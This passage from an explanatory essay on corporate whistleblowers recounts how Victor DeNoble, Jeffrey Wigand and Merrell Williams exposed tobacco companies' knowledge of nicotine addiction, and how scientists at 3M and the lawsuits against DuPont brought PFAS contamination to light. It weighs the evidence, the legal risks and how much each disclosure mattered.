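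To compare the substitutes with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed to measure how much a rat wanted a drug. They ran a tube into the rat's vein and put it in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other delivered a dose of nicotine. Psychologists call a drug a reinforcer if it makes a rat press more often and keep pressing. Earlier researchers had tried this with nicotine, but they had used food to get the rats to press, so it was hard to tell whether the rats were working for the food or the drug. DeNoble's group used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen, and the rats pressed for nicotine alone.

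The group then used two other drugs to find out where the nicotine was acting. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not press for nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain, kept pressing. The rats were therefore pressing for nicotine's effect on the brain.

This fell short of proof that nicotine is addictive, and DeNoble wrote memos telling his managers so. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, though they don't work very hard for alcohol either. Mele found that rats became tolerant of nicotine and needed higher doses to feel the same effects, which is common with addictive drugs. But when the researchers abruptly stopped the nicotine, the rats' behaviour didn't change, and at the time many scientists considered withdrawal symptoms essential to addiction. In a memo recommending DeNoble for promotion,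 his manager called this result the "most important for PM and the industry". DeNoble remembers it as the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

DeNoble's work on acetaldehyde was even more secret. Cigarette smoke contains almost as much acetaldehyde as nicotine, and the body also produces it when breaking down alcohol. Rats pressed a lever for a combination of the two chemicals at doses too low for either to work alone, and the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. Executives in New York asked which ratio worked best, and preliminary data pointed to equal amounts. A colleague then used the levels of the two chemicals in existing brands to predict sales, with 96 per cent accuracy according to notes of a June 1982 meeting. This is weak evidence about why people bought those brands, because successful cigarettes may have resembled one another for other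 reasons. DeNoble says executives discussed using the ratio in a product for South America, but he doesn't know of any cigarette that Philip Morris changed because of his research.

### A paper withdrawn twice

In January 1983 Philip Morris allowed DeNoble to submit the lever experiments to the journal *Psychopharmacology*. The journal accepted the paper after peer review and planned to print it in September, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. By then company lawyers had spent months in the laboratory copying its documents. When the president of Philip Morris USA toured the laboratory that November, he asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer, and asked whether a government agency would use the same test. DeNoble said it would, and by his account the lawyer replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical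 company!"

On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager praised the group's work, then told him to end the experiments and kill the animals. He was told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He could take a much lesser job, leave with a cash settlement, or stay on the payroll while he looked for work elsewhere, and he chose the last. The next week the company called him back to open a safe, and he found that the cages, equipment and data were gone.

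DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement that never expired. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. He and Mele sent two papers to the journal anyway and presented other results at scientific meetings. A company lawyer wrote to him twice, warning in the second letter that any further breach "will result in action being taken". One paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the lever paper for the second time, and it was still unpublished when he testified in the fraud case.

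The agreement kept him quiet for most of the next eight years. In 1988, a Surgeon General's report concluded that nicotine is addictive, drawing on research from outside the industry. DeNoble's paper might have led to that conclusion sooner, but probably not by much, since other scientists had already published at least three studies of rats pressing levers for nicotine. Outsiders still lacked evidence of how much the companies knew.

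### The 1994 hearings

That evidence mattered to David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, who wanted to regulate cigarettes. US law defines a drug partly by whether its maker intends it to affect the body. Kessler therefore needed to show that companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and few people outside the companies could tell him whether they did. FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in February 1994, but he said he was bound by a secrecy agreement.

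On March 31 Congressman Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, released the withdrawn paper. Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Waxman thought the company probably had no legal duty to publish, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. DeNoble would therefore have struggled to get protection for revealing that Philip Morris had forced the paper's withdrawal if the law covered only reports of violations.

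On April 14 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified to Waxman's subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Members of Congress pressed Philip Morris about its former scientists, and the company released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements. The two described their experiments to the subcommittee on April 28. The Justice Department later investigated whether the executives had committed perjury, but charged none of them. They had testified only about their beliefs, and "addiction" had more than one scientific meaning.

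### Wigand at Brown & Williamson

One of the seven was Thomas Sandefur, the chief executive of Brown & Williamson (B&W), the third-largest American cigarette maker. Jeffrey Wigand watched him on television. Wigand had been B&W's head of research until the company fired him in March 1993. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), a *Vanity Fair* profile, describes him as prickly and quick to anger. He was a biochemist who had spent most of his career in health care companies. At B&W he had a staff of 243 and a salary of $300,000, and he says he took the job to develop a safer cigarette.

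Wigand's account of what went wrong begins with a meeting in Vancouver in September 1989, where scientists from B&W and its parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), discussed less hazardous cigarettes. Wigand says a B&W lawyer, Kendrick Wells, cut those discussions from the minutes. The company feared that if it called one cigarette safer, smokers' lawyers would argue that it had admitted the others were dangerous. Wigand says Sandefur later told him to drop the subject for the same reason. B&W denied that this conversation took place. Wells testified that the chief executive at the time of the meeting had asked Wigand to revise the minutes.

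Wigand's central claim about nicotine was that B&W manipulated its effect without adding any. *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (Lautenberg, 1996), a speech by a US senator, reproduces the television interview in which Wigand explained this. Ammonia compounds make smoke less acidic, which leaves more nicotine in a form that the body absorbs quickly, so the same amount has a stronger effect on the smoker. *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995), a *Wall Street Journal* article, covered two internal B&W reports that supported his claim and described ammonia's use across the industry.

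B&W had also developed a tobacco plant called Y-1, with about twice the usual nicotine, and had it grown in Brazil. Kessler told Congress about Y-1 in June 1994, and B&W replied that it had wanted to reduce tar while keeping the nicotine level the same. Wigand was secretly advising the FDA by then. According to Brenner, he had reportedly tutored Kessler on ammonia, and he may have helped the agency ask B&W for specific documents. Specific requests were useful because tobacco companies often answered a subpoena by delivering tons of paper.

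Wigand dates his final break with Sandefur to a dispute over coumarin, a sweet flavouring. B&W had taken it out of cigarettes but still used it in a pipe tobacco, Sir Walter Raleigh. In 1992 Wigand read a federal report that coumarin caused tumours in rats and mice. He says he asked the company to remove it at once, and that Sandefur refused to do so until there was a substitute, because sales would suffer. A company lawyer later said that B&W had used coumarin in a way that was "entirely safe for humans" and had since stopped. Wigand called coumarin a lung carcinogen, a stronger claim than the rodent evidence supported. In 2000 the World Health Organization's cancer agency judged that it could not classify coumarin as a cause of cancer in people. Wigand's request was still reasonable, because B&W could have changed a flavouring much more easily than removed nicotine.

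After firing Wigand, B&W sued him for discussing his severance package with a friend, and stopped his severance pay and medical benefits. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care. To get the benefits back, he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. OpenAI later used departing employees' shares to put similar pressure on them. Wigand told Brenner that if the company had left him alone, he would probably have found another job and gone away.

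### Why CBS held the interview

Lowell Bergman, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, first approached Wigand in early 1994 for help with technical papers from Philip Morris. CBS paid Wigand as a consultant on a report about fire-safe cigarettes, and Bergman spent the next year and a half gaining his trust. In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview about Brown & Williamson. On September 12 CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned the programme's staff that the network could be sued for tortious interference with contract if it broadcast the interview.

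A person commits this wrong by knowingly and improperly getting someone to break a contract with someone else. The modern version goes back to an English case of 1853, Lumley v. Gye, in which a theatre manager persuaded a singer to abandon her contract with a rival. Chasteen (1998), in *In Search of a Smoking Gun*, worked through the theory as it applied to CBS. B&W would have had to show that:

1. it had a contract with Wigand;
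2. CBS knew of the contract;
3. CBS intentionally induced him to break it;
4. CBS acted improperly in doing so;
5. B&W suffered a loss as a result.

CBS was vulnerable on the second and third points. Wigand had given the programme a copy of his agreement before the interview. A journalist who merely accepts an offer from a willing source may escape liability, but Bergman had pursued Wigand, who at first would not even come to the phone. The truth of Wigand's claims would not have protected CBS, because truth defeats a libel claim but a true disclosure still breaks a confidentiality agreement. The damages could also have been enormous, since in 1985 a Texas jury had awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion from Texaco on the same theory.

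CBS's best defence was that it had not acted improperly. Courts weigh the defendant's motives and the public interest, and Chasteen argued that a reporter investigating a threat to public health should win. James Goodale, a leading press lawyer, could find no reported case in which anyone had sued a news organisation for publishing on the basis of this claim alone. But CBS's constitutional protection was uncertain. In 1991 the Supreme Court had allowed a man to sue two newspapers for breaking a promise to keep his name secret, because laws that apply to everyone also apply to the press.

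Some of CBS's decisions had added to the risk. Taylor's *Lame Journalism Makes Bad Law* lists a $12,000 consulting fee, a promise to cover Wigand if anyone sued him for libel, and a written promise not to air the interview without his consent. A jury might have taken the fee as payment for breaking his contract. Critics also pointed out that CBS was negotiating a sale to Westinghouse, and that the family of its chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled the tobacco company Lorillard, which was buying several brands from B&W. Tisch denied playing any part in the decision. CBS would probably have won a lawsuit, but even a small chance of losing billions could have frightened a company that was about to be sold.

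The theory has since fared badly in court. In 2023 a New York judge dismissed Donald Trump's claim that the *New York Times* had induced his niece to break a confidentiality agreement. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *MSG revives legal theory that once haunted 60 Minutes* describes a newer claim by Madison Square Garden against the magazine *Wired*. Such a suit can deter journalists even if it fails, because they must pay for a defence and may have to fight to keep their sources' names secret.

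On November 12, 1995, *60 Minutes* broadcast a version of the report without Wigand. On November 29, lawyers for Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies, questioned him under oath in Pascagoula, with about fifteen industry lawyers present. A Kentucky judge had ordered him not to talk about B&W, and his own lawyer had warned him that he might go to jail when he got home. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the sealed transcript and published extracts on January 26, 1996. With much of the information now public, CBS broadcast the interview on February 4.

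No federal whistleblower law covered warnings about the safety of cigarettes, and Congress did not create the trade-secret immunity until 2016. Wigand depended on people who needed his evidence. Richard Scruggs, one of Mississippi's lead lawyers, represented him for free, and CBS paid his costs when B&W sued him for fraud, theft and breach of contract. The company dropped that suit in 1997 as part of the industry's negotiations with the states. By then his marriage had broken down, and he was teaching high school for about a tenth of his old salary.

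### The dossier and the company's case

B&W's lawyers had also hired a private investigation firm and a public relations man, John Scanlon. The firm compiled a 500-page dossier on Wigand, and Scanlon passed its allegations to journalists. The dossier had sections on unlawful activity, lies under oath and mental illness. It included an arrest for shoplifting, but also a letter Wigand had sent when returning a damaged knife to its maker.

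Reporters handled this material differently. A Louisville television station broadcast a report about Wigand's marriage after an anonymous tip. A local newspaper reporter who received a similar tip suspected that the industry had sent it, and looked further. When B&W gave the whole dossier to the *Wall Street Journal*, the editors decided to check every allegation. Their reporter, Suein Hwang, spent seven hours going through the dossier with an investigator working for Wigand's side. The paper's front-page story found little evidence for many of the charges. The campaign against Wigand also became part of the *60 Minutes* report.

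Some of the allegations had a basis. Wigand admitted leaving a shop with a bottle of liquor he hadn't paid for, though the court dismissed the case. He and his wife gave Brenner conflicting accounts of a violent quarrel in 1994. Neither matter was relevant to what he knew about nicotine.

B&W had better arguments about Wigand's work and evidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, the company's lawyer said it had fired him for being "less than truthful" and abusive to colleagues. Wigand had a grievance, and two television networks or their lawyers had paid him for technical advice. He had also contradicted himself under oath, having testified in an earlier deposition for the Justice Department that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud at B&W. Wigand said that his severance agreement bound him at the time and that he had followed advice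 from the company's legal department.

The company also attacked Wigand's diary, which recorded conversations with Sandefur and Wells. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (1996) reports that B&W's lawyers called it "entirely made up". They got him to admit one wrong date but did not substantiate the charge that he had invented the diary. The original had disappeared, and he had destroyed research papers that a colleague in England had faxed to his home. Sandefur died that July, so nobody could test the two men's accounts against each other at a trial. Wigand's reports of private conversations depend mostly on his honesty, but B&W's own files support his claims about nicotine and the lawyers' control of research.

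### Merrell Williams's documents

Many of those files became public because of Merrell Williams, a former bartender and car salesman with a doctorate in theatre. In 1988 he took a $9-an-hour job as a paralegal at Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a Louisville law firm that represented B&W. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013), he went through boxes of company records and marked the sensitive ones for review. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1993, after heart surgery, he sought compensation from the firm, which went to court to stop him from disclosing the documents.

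Williams gave the papers to Scruggs in 1994. Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, took them to Waxman that May. Scruggs also helped Williams buy a house and a sailboat, and paid him $3,000 a month for a job with no duties. B&W called the documents stolen. Williams had also worked for the company's lawyers, and clients need to be able to speak to their lawyers in confidence. Those are serious objections to what he did. The payments raise doubts about his motives, but they cast little doubt on the documents, because B&W's staff and lawyers had written them years before.

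In a 1963 memo, B&W's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Other papers described BAT-funded research in Europe on nicotine and health. Wigand says he learned of some of these studies only by reading Williams's copies, although he had been B&W's head of research.

Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, received a set of the papers from a sender who signed himself "Mr. Butts", and put it in the university library. B&W sued to have it removed, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents*, but lost. In July 1995 the university put the papers on the internet, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles about them by Glantz's group. One of these, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*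 (1995), examined how industry lawyers had helped choose which scientific projects to fund. It also drew on papers from Congress and from a former BAT officer, so the researchers had evidence besides the papers Williams had taken.

### The 1998 settlement

In its suit, filed in May 1994, Mississippi sought to recover what it had spent treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. This was a new argument. Smokers had usually lost in court because juries thought they had chosen the risk, but the state had made no such choice. Other states filed similar suits. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others and settled with several states in March 1996. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota reached separate settlements in 1997 and 1998, worth about $40 billion over 25 years.

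On November 23, 1998, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, B&W and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. Its main terms were:

- The companies would pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying after that, with adjustments for inflation and for the number of cigarettes sold.
- They would stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, and would not target young people.
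- They would close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had funded science that suited them.
- They would put documents from the lawsuits on public websites and pay for a foundation to discourage smoking.
- The states would give up their claims for past and future health costs, though individual smokers could still sue.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing. They raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the bill.

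The Ramsey Law Library in Minnesota credits Williams's papers with leading to a $246 billion settlement, a total that combines the 1998 agreement with the four earlier deals. Scruggs told Brenner that none of it would have happened without Williams and Wigand, but he had paid Williams and represented Wigand. Mississippi's lawyers had thought of their legal argument in 1993, before they received evidence from either man.

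Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, produced far more evidence than any insider did. Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages from across the industry. The judge also ordered the companies to give up tens of thousands of documents they had claimed were confidential communications with lawyers. This evidence covered every major company, and nobody could object that a paralegal had stolen it. Minnesota used it at a trial from January to May 1998 and settled for more than $6 billion just before the jury was due to decide.

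Williams's documents probably made that discovery more productive. Lawyers learned from them which projects and people to ask about. The documents also suggested that B&W had used its lawyers to hide research, which weakened its claims to confidentiality. And they helped end the industry's record of never paying damages to a smoker. In August 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of them ordered B&W to pay one smoker $750,000, and the verdict survived years of appeals. The states might have won large settlements without Williams, but probably later.

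Wigand's contribution to the settlement is harder to establish. Mississippi settled before its trial began, so no jury there heard him. But he could explain technical documents and describe the company from the inside, and the attacks on him drew public attention to the case. Liggett settled about six weeks after his interview aired, but its controlling shareholder was also trying to take over a rival, so the timing is weak evidence that the interview led to the settlement. DeNoble's results concerned only Philip Morris, and much of what he knew was in reports that lawyers would have obtained through discovery.

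The two scientists had a clearer effect on the FDA, which needed people who could explain what the companies intended. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes, relying on evidence that manufacturers designed them to deliver nicotine. B&W and other companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not given the FDA that authority. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009.

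## 3M: the chemists who found PFAS in human blood

Kris Hansen, a chemist at 3M in Minnesota, found one of the company's chemicals in the blood of people across the United States. Unlike Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand, who knew that their employers were hiding something, she told herself and others for about twenty years that the chemical was safe.

The chemical was PFOS (perfluorooctanesulfonic acid), one of a large family called PFAS, whose molecules contain chains of carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. Those bonds are extremely strong, so these chemicals resist heat, oil and water, and some of them never break down in nature. From the 1950s 3M sold them in Scotchgard, a stain repellent, in Scotchban, a coating for food packaging, and later in firefighting foam. Scotchgard and Scotchban contained related compounds that turn into PFOS and then degrade no further, though PFOS wasn't an official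 ingredient of either. In the body, PFOS attaches to proteins and leaves very slowly. In *Phaseout of PFOS*, Auer (2000), who ran the chemical control division of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put its half-life in people at about four years, so someone who stopped taking it in would still carry half of it four years later. 3M also sold DuPont a similarly persistent relative, PFOA, for making Teflon.

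### Looking for clean blood

In 1997 Hansen was 28 and had worked at 3M for about a year. Her boss, Jim Johnson, had hired an outside laboratory to measure PFOS in factory workers' blood. For comparison, the laboratory also tested Red Cross blood from the general public. That blood should have contained no PFOS, but the laboratory kept finding a contaminant in it. Johnson asked Hansen to find out whether the laboratory had made a mistake. About 25 years later, she told the story to Sharon Lerner, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) is the source for most of what follows about Hansen.

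Hansen ran blood through a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weighing them, and saw what looked like PFOS. She then added liquid chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample before the machine weighs them, and this left little doubt that it was PFOS. When she told Johnson, he said "This changes everything", went into his office and closed the door. He took early retirement soon afterwards.

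Her new boss, Dale Bacon, suggested that she had made a mistake. Other managers suspected the equipment, so she cleaned the spectrometer, then the whole laboratory, and repeatedly tested her syringes, bags and tubes. 3M bought three more spectrometers and sent her to their manufacturer to repeat her tests. She tested blood from hundreds of people and more than a dozen blood banks, and found PFOS in every sample. One day a 3M epidemiologist, Geary Olsen, brought her some vials. When she reported the next morning that they contained PFOS, he told her that the blood had come from his horse, which had not been exposed to carpets treated with Scotchgard.

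Hansen thought Olsen was trying to humiliate her, but his objection was fair. A contaminated instrument would also detect PFOS in every sample. She answered part of the objection with data from laboratory rats. Rats that ate more fish meal had more PFOS, which suggested that the chemical was spreading through the food chain and could reach an animal that had never touched a 3M product. To rule out contamination, she needed blood with no PFOS in it.

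She and her team tested blood collected in the 1980s and 1990s in rural China, where few people used 3M's products, and found no PFOS in some of the samples. Blood taken before 3M invented PFOS had none either, while Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 contained it. Dirty equipment would have contaminated the clean samples too, so the PFOS had to be in the blood itself.

3M's *Meeting Request to Discuss Fluorochemicals* (1998), a letter to Auer, reported a low average of about 30 parts per billion in American blood-bank samples, compared with parts per million in factory workers. A later study of 645 Red Cross donors, *Perfluorooctanesulfonate and Other Fluorochemicals in the Serum*, found levels from about 4 to 1,656 parts per billion, so a few donors had as much as some workers.

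### What 3M already knew

In 1998 a company librarian left a 1981 article by 3M scientists in Hansen's mailbox. It described a way to measure fluorine in blood. Richard Newmark, one of the scientists named in it, still worked at 3M, and Hansen went to see him. He told her that in the 1970s two academics, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, had found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard could be the source. Newmark's own experiments had then identified the chemical as PFOS, but company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit this. Hansen took notes, and Bacon told her to type them up but, as she remembers it, not to email them. Newmark told ProPublica that he could no longer remember any of this, but the notes survive because Minnesota's attorney general later obtained them in a lawsuit.

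Nobody told Hansen about 3M's animal studies. In the late 1970s, 3M scientists had fed rats PFOS every day, and about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the second-lowest dose in the experiment, killed half the rats that received it. A daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. The studies gave 3M a reason to look for subtler effects, though they didn't show that PFOS was harming the public, because people were taking in at least thousands of times less than the monkeys. A 1979 internal report called the chemical "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

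That year 3M executives consulted a respected toxicologist, Harold Hodge. They told him that PFOS had killed animals and caused liver abnormalities in factory workers, but they did not tell him everything they knew. Hodge urged them to find out whether PFOS was present in the general population. He warned that if the levels were high and widespread and the half-life was long, "we could have a serious problem." The official meeting notes omitted this warning.

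3M tells this history differently on its website. It says that nobody in the 1970s could measure these compounds directly in human blood, and that 3M led development of the tools that let it find PFOS in the general population in the late 1990s. This may well be true of precise measurement at a few parts per billion. But identifying a chemical is easier than measuring it exactly, and Newmark said he had identified PFOS twenty years earlier. In 1991, Johnson sent Bacon a report on measuring PFOS in biological fluids with a mass spectrometer.

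3M was also inconsistent about when it had known. Its *TSCA Section 8(e)* notice to the EPA, dated May 15, 1998, acknowledged that scientists had known since the 1970s that the general population's blood contained organic fluorochemicals. Two years later, when the company announced the finding to the press, an executive called it a "complete surprise". The notice may have been referring to Taves and Guy's work, which had not established which chemical was in the blood, but an informed executive still had little reason to be surprised.

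### The meeting with the chief executive

In early 1999 Hansen presented her results to 3M's chief executive, Livio DeSimone. Before she could get far, executives asked why she had done the research, who had told her to do it, and whom she had told. DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. According to Hansen, Bacon then gave the PFOS research to another scientist and told Hansen to run only the experiments a supervisor requested, share the data only with that supervisor, and not ask what the results meant.

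She felt this was a punishment. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act she would have had only 30 days to complain, and a change of duties is harder to challenge than a dismissal. She had also never thought of herself as a whistleblower. When her managers first doubted her, her father, a celebrated 3M engineer who had helped develop the company's N95 mask, had suggested that she go straight to the top executives. She had found the idea preposterous for someone so new.

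She didn't know that 3M had already given some of her results to the EPA. In its May 1998 notice, the company reported finding PFOS in blood from around the country, and a year later it reported 14 more fluorochemicals that her team had detected. It left out the animal studies of the 1970s and wrote that PFOS had caused "no adverse effects" at the levels found in its workers.

### Richard Purdy's resignation

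Richard Purdy, an ecotoxicologist at 3M, knew what the law required the company to report, and he thought 3M was not reporting it. On March 28, 1999, he emailed his resignation to several 3M managers, including Bacon, and to Auer and another EPA official. In the email, he called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB" (Purdy 1999, *Rich Purdy's resignation*). PCBs are persistent industrial chemicals whose manufacture the United States had banned twenty years earlier.

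His main allegations were specific:

- Shortly before the notice of May 1998, 3M had found PFOS in eaglets so young that they had eaten only fish from remote lakes. This meant that the chemical had spread far from any factory and was moving up the food chain. 3M had told the EPA merely that PFOS was in the blood of animals.
- He had calculated that PFOS was probably harming sea mammals. The committee that decided what to report wanted a better measurement of PFOS in fish meal first, and three months later nobody had made it.
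- He had asked for a sample of the chemical to test for nine months, and then learned that the division had apparently had one all along.
- 3M had waited until January 1999 to start telling its customers. Feeling guilty, he had told some of them himself.
- Managers had told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the issue by email, because of how this might look in a lawsuit.

Purdy's claim about sea mammals is the weakest item. He put the probability of harm at "greater than 100%", which is impossible, though he may have meant that the estimated exposure exceeded a harmful level. His data were also preliminary, so it was reasonable for the committee to want a better number, but much less reasonable to leave the work undone for months.

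3M's managers asked Purdy to stay rather than punishing him, and he agreed within about three weeks. One of them, Mike Santoro, later testified that he had wanted to "manage through this" and try to satisfy Purdy's concerns, according to FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*. Purdy left for good in February 2000 after 19 years at the company, Minnesota Public Radio (2005) reported.

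Three months later, on May 16, 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and the chemicals that turn into it. The EPA had been in contact with 3M about PFOS since the spring of 1998, ten months before Purdy's letter. Auer attributed the agency's concern to the widespread human exposure, which Hansen had documented, and to a new study in which the offspring of rats fed PFOS died, in some cases two generations later. He also admitted that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best", so the agency needed 3M to act voluntarily. This may explain why the EPA publicly praised the company for "coming forward voluntarily", although Auer had received Purdy's letter a year earlier. The letter may have made the agency press harder, but Hansen's measurements probably did more to end PFOS production.

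### The duty to report, and what breaking it cost

The committee that delayed Purdy's assessment existed because of section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under that section, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company is exempt only if it actually knows that the EPA already has the information.

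This duty, like the similar one for consumer products, makes concealing a danger a violation that an employee can report. But the company judges its own evidence first. In the spring of 1978, a 3M committee considered whether the new animal studies or the chemicals in workers' blood indicated a substantial risk. According to Spencer (2021), a reporter for the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, its members knew that they would have 15 days to tell the government if so, and decided that the evidence was too weak. 3M did later tell the EPA about the chemicals in its workers' blood.

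In the spring of 2000, the EPA requested 3M's unpublished studies on fluorochemicals, and by the end of the year the company had handed over more than 1,300. 3M then reviewed them and identified 34 that might have been reportable.

In 2006 3M paid a penalty of $1,521,983 for 244 alleged violations, most of them late reports on various chemicals. According to the EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006), the two sides had agreed on penalty rates in advance under an audit programme that rewards companies for disclosing their own violations. The rates were $15,000 for each late study with human data and $6,000 for any other late study, so 3M paid at most $249,000 for the 34 fluorochemical studies. The company admitted no violation, except that it accepted ten of the other counts for the purpose of its compliance record, and the EPA did not decide whether 3M had been required to report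 any of the 34 studies.

3M (2024) announced that it would pay American water suppliers up to $12.5 billion by 2036 in a settlement to treat drinking water for PFAS, about 8,000 times the penalty for late reporting. Although the two sums are for different things, a company that expected to pay only the penalty would have had little financial reason to report early. The settlement received final court approval two months before Hansen's story appeared, so her disclosure had no effect on it.

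### DuPont and Robert Bilott

No DuPont scientist told the EPA what the company knew about PFOA, but the evidence came out anyway, so DuPont is a good test of how much it matters whether insiders come forward.

In 1998 a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Tennant's cows were dying beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill. Bilott sued in 1999 and for months found nothing to explain the deaths. A team of veterinarians, half of them chosen by DuPont, blamed poor husbandry. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Rich, 2016) reports that Bilott then found a DuPont letter mentioning PFOA, a substance he had never heard of. His chemistry expert vaguely remembered reading about a similar compound, 3M's PFOS. When DuPont refused to give Bilott everything it had on PFOA, a court ordered it to comply.

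DuPont sent more than 110,000 pages, from which Bilott learned that the company had known since 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, after 3M had reported birth defects in rats, DuPont checked the babies of seven workers and found eye defects in two. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was in the local water supply. In 1991 its scientists set a safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, and DuPont found three times that level in one district's water. It did not tell the public or the Tennants.

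On March 6, 2001, Bilott sent regulators a 972-page brief with the documents attached. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found, and lost. Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, told the judges who had to approve the EPA's settlement with DuPont that the agency had not previously known that PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus. In 1997 the EPA had asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results.

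The theoretical maximum penalty for withholding that one set of results for nearly twenty years was $183.8 million. The EPA settled all eight of its counts for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects. Nakayama, the agency's head of enforcement, explained that a judge might have limited the penalty to the five years before the complaint, which would have cut it to $16.6 million, or might have found the data less important than the agency did. DuPont argued that the data merely confirmed what it had already reported from animals.

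Bilott also sued on behalf of about 70,000 people who had been drinking the water. In a 2004 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for an independent study of their health, and nearly all of them gave blood in return for $400. From 2011, the study's scientists reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had never collected this evidence, so no whistleblower could have supplied it.

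Discovery therefore revealed far more to the public than any single employee at either company did, as it had with tobacco. But it began only after a farmer had lost his herd and found a lawyer willing to sue. DuPont had known about the water since 1984, 17 years before Bilott wrote to the EPA, and an employee could have told the agency then. Some employees clearly had worries, and one warned his wife, who could do nothing about the problem. Darlene Kiger told Rich that her first husband, a chemist in DuPont's PFOA laboratory, stopped bringing his work clothes home in 1976 because the company had found that the chemical was causing health problems.

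Insiders may also have helped Bilott indirectly. If 3M's announcement about PFOS prompted the article his expert remembered, Hansen's work helped Bilott recognise what he was looking for.

Discovery also can't recover what people never wrote down or didn't keep, which made the instruction in Purdy's letter so useful to 3M. For a time staff also stamped papers "attorney-client privilege". The company's medical director told Minnesota Public Radio that this practice was brief and had little effect. In a *Motion to Compel* (2022), lawyers suing 3M complained that it had never produced one employee's files and laboratory notebook, although it had kept other papers from the same period.

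### Silence without threats

Hansen moved to 3M's medical devices team after the phase-out and avoided the subject of fluorochemicals for 19 years. In 2021 a former professor sent her a comedy programme's report on PFAS. She replied that it was full of inaccuracies, but when he asked what they were, she couldn't say. She looked up the health effects of PFOS for the first time and read about studies linking it to weaker responses to vaccines in children and to problems with hormones, fertility and the liver. Then she read the internal documents that Minnesota had released after 3M settled the state's lawsuit for $850 million, and found her own notes among them. 3M eliminated her job in October 2022, and three months later she wrote to Lerner.

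Hansen warned no one because she didn't believe there was a danger. Her colleagues grew cold and her managers took her project away, but her account doesn't mention anything like the contract and lawyer's letter that Philip Morris had used to keep DeNoble quiet.

3M had divided the knowledge that might have convinced Hansen. She knew how widespread PFOS was, a few others knew what it did to animals, and the lawyers knew about Newmark's results. ProPublica compares this to a practice described by the management theorists Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, in which organisations split a secret into pieces so that no one person can put it together. Hansen's piece stayed separate because Bacon had ordered her not to ask what her results meant.

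Her superiors reassured her that factory workers had far more PFOS in their blood than the public and were fine. The claim sounded scientific and came from the company's medical director, and she was trained to detect chemicals, not to judge their effects. "I wasn't about to challenge that," she told Lerner. She also faced constant demands for new tests. Each was defensible, since a surprising result needs checking, but proving that PFOS was in the blood left her little time to ask what it did there.

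Whistleblower laws do little for someone who has been talked out of her suspicions. She also had no duty to go public under Richard De George's conditions, because although she had taken her findings all the way to the chief executive, she didn't think the product would do serious harm.

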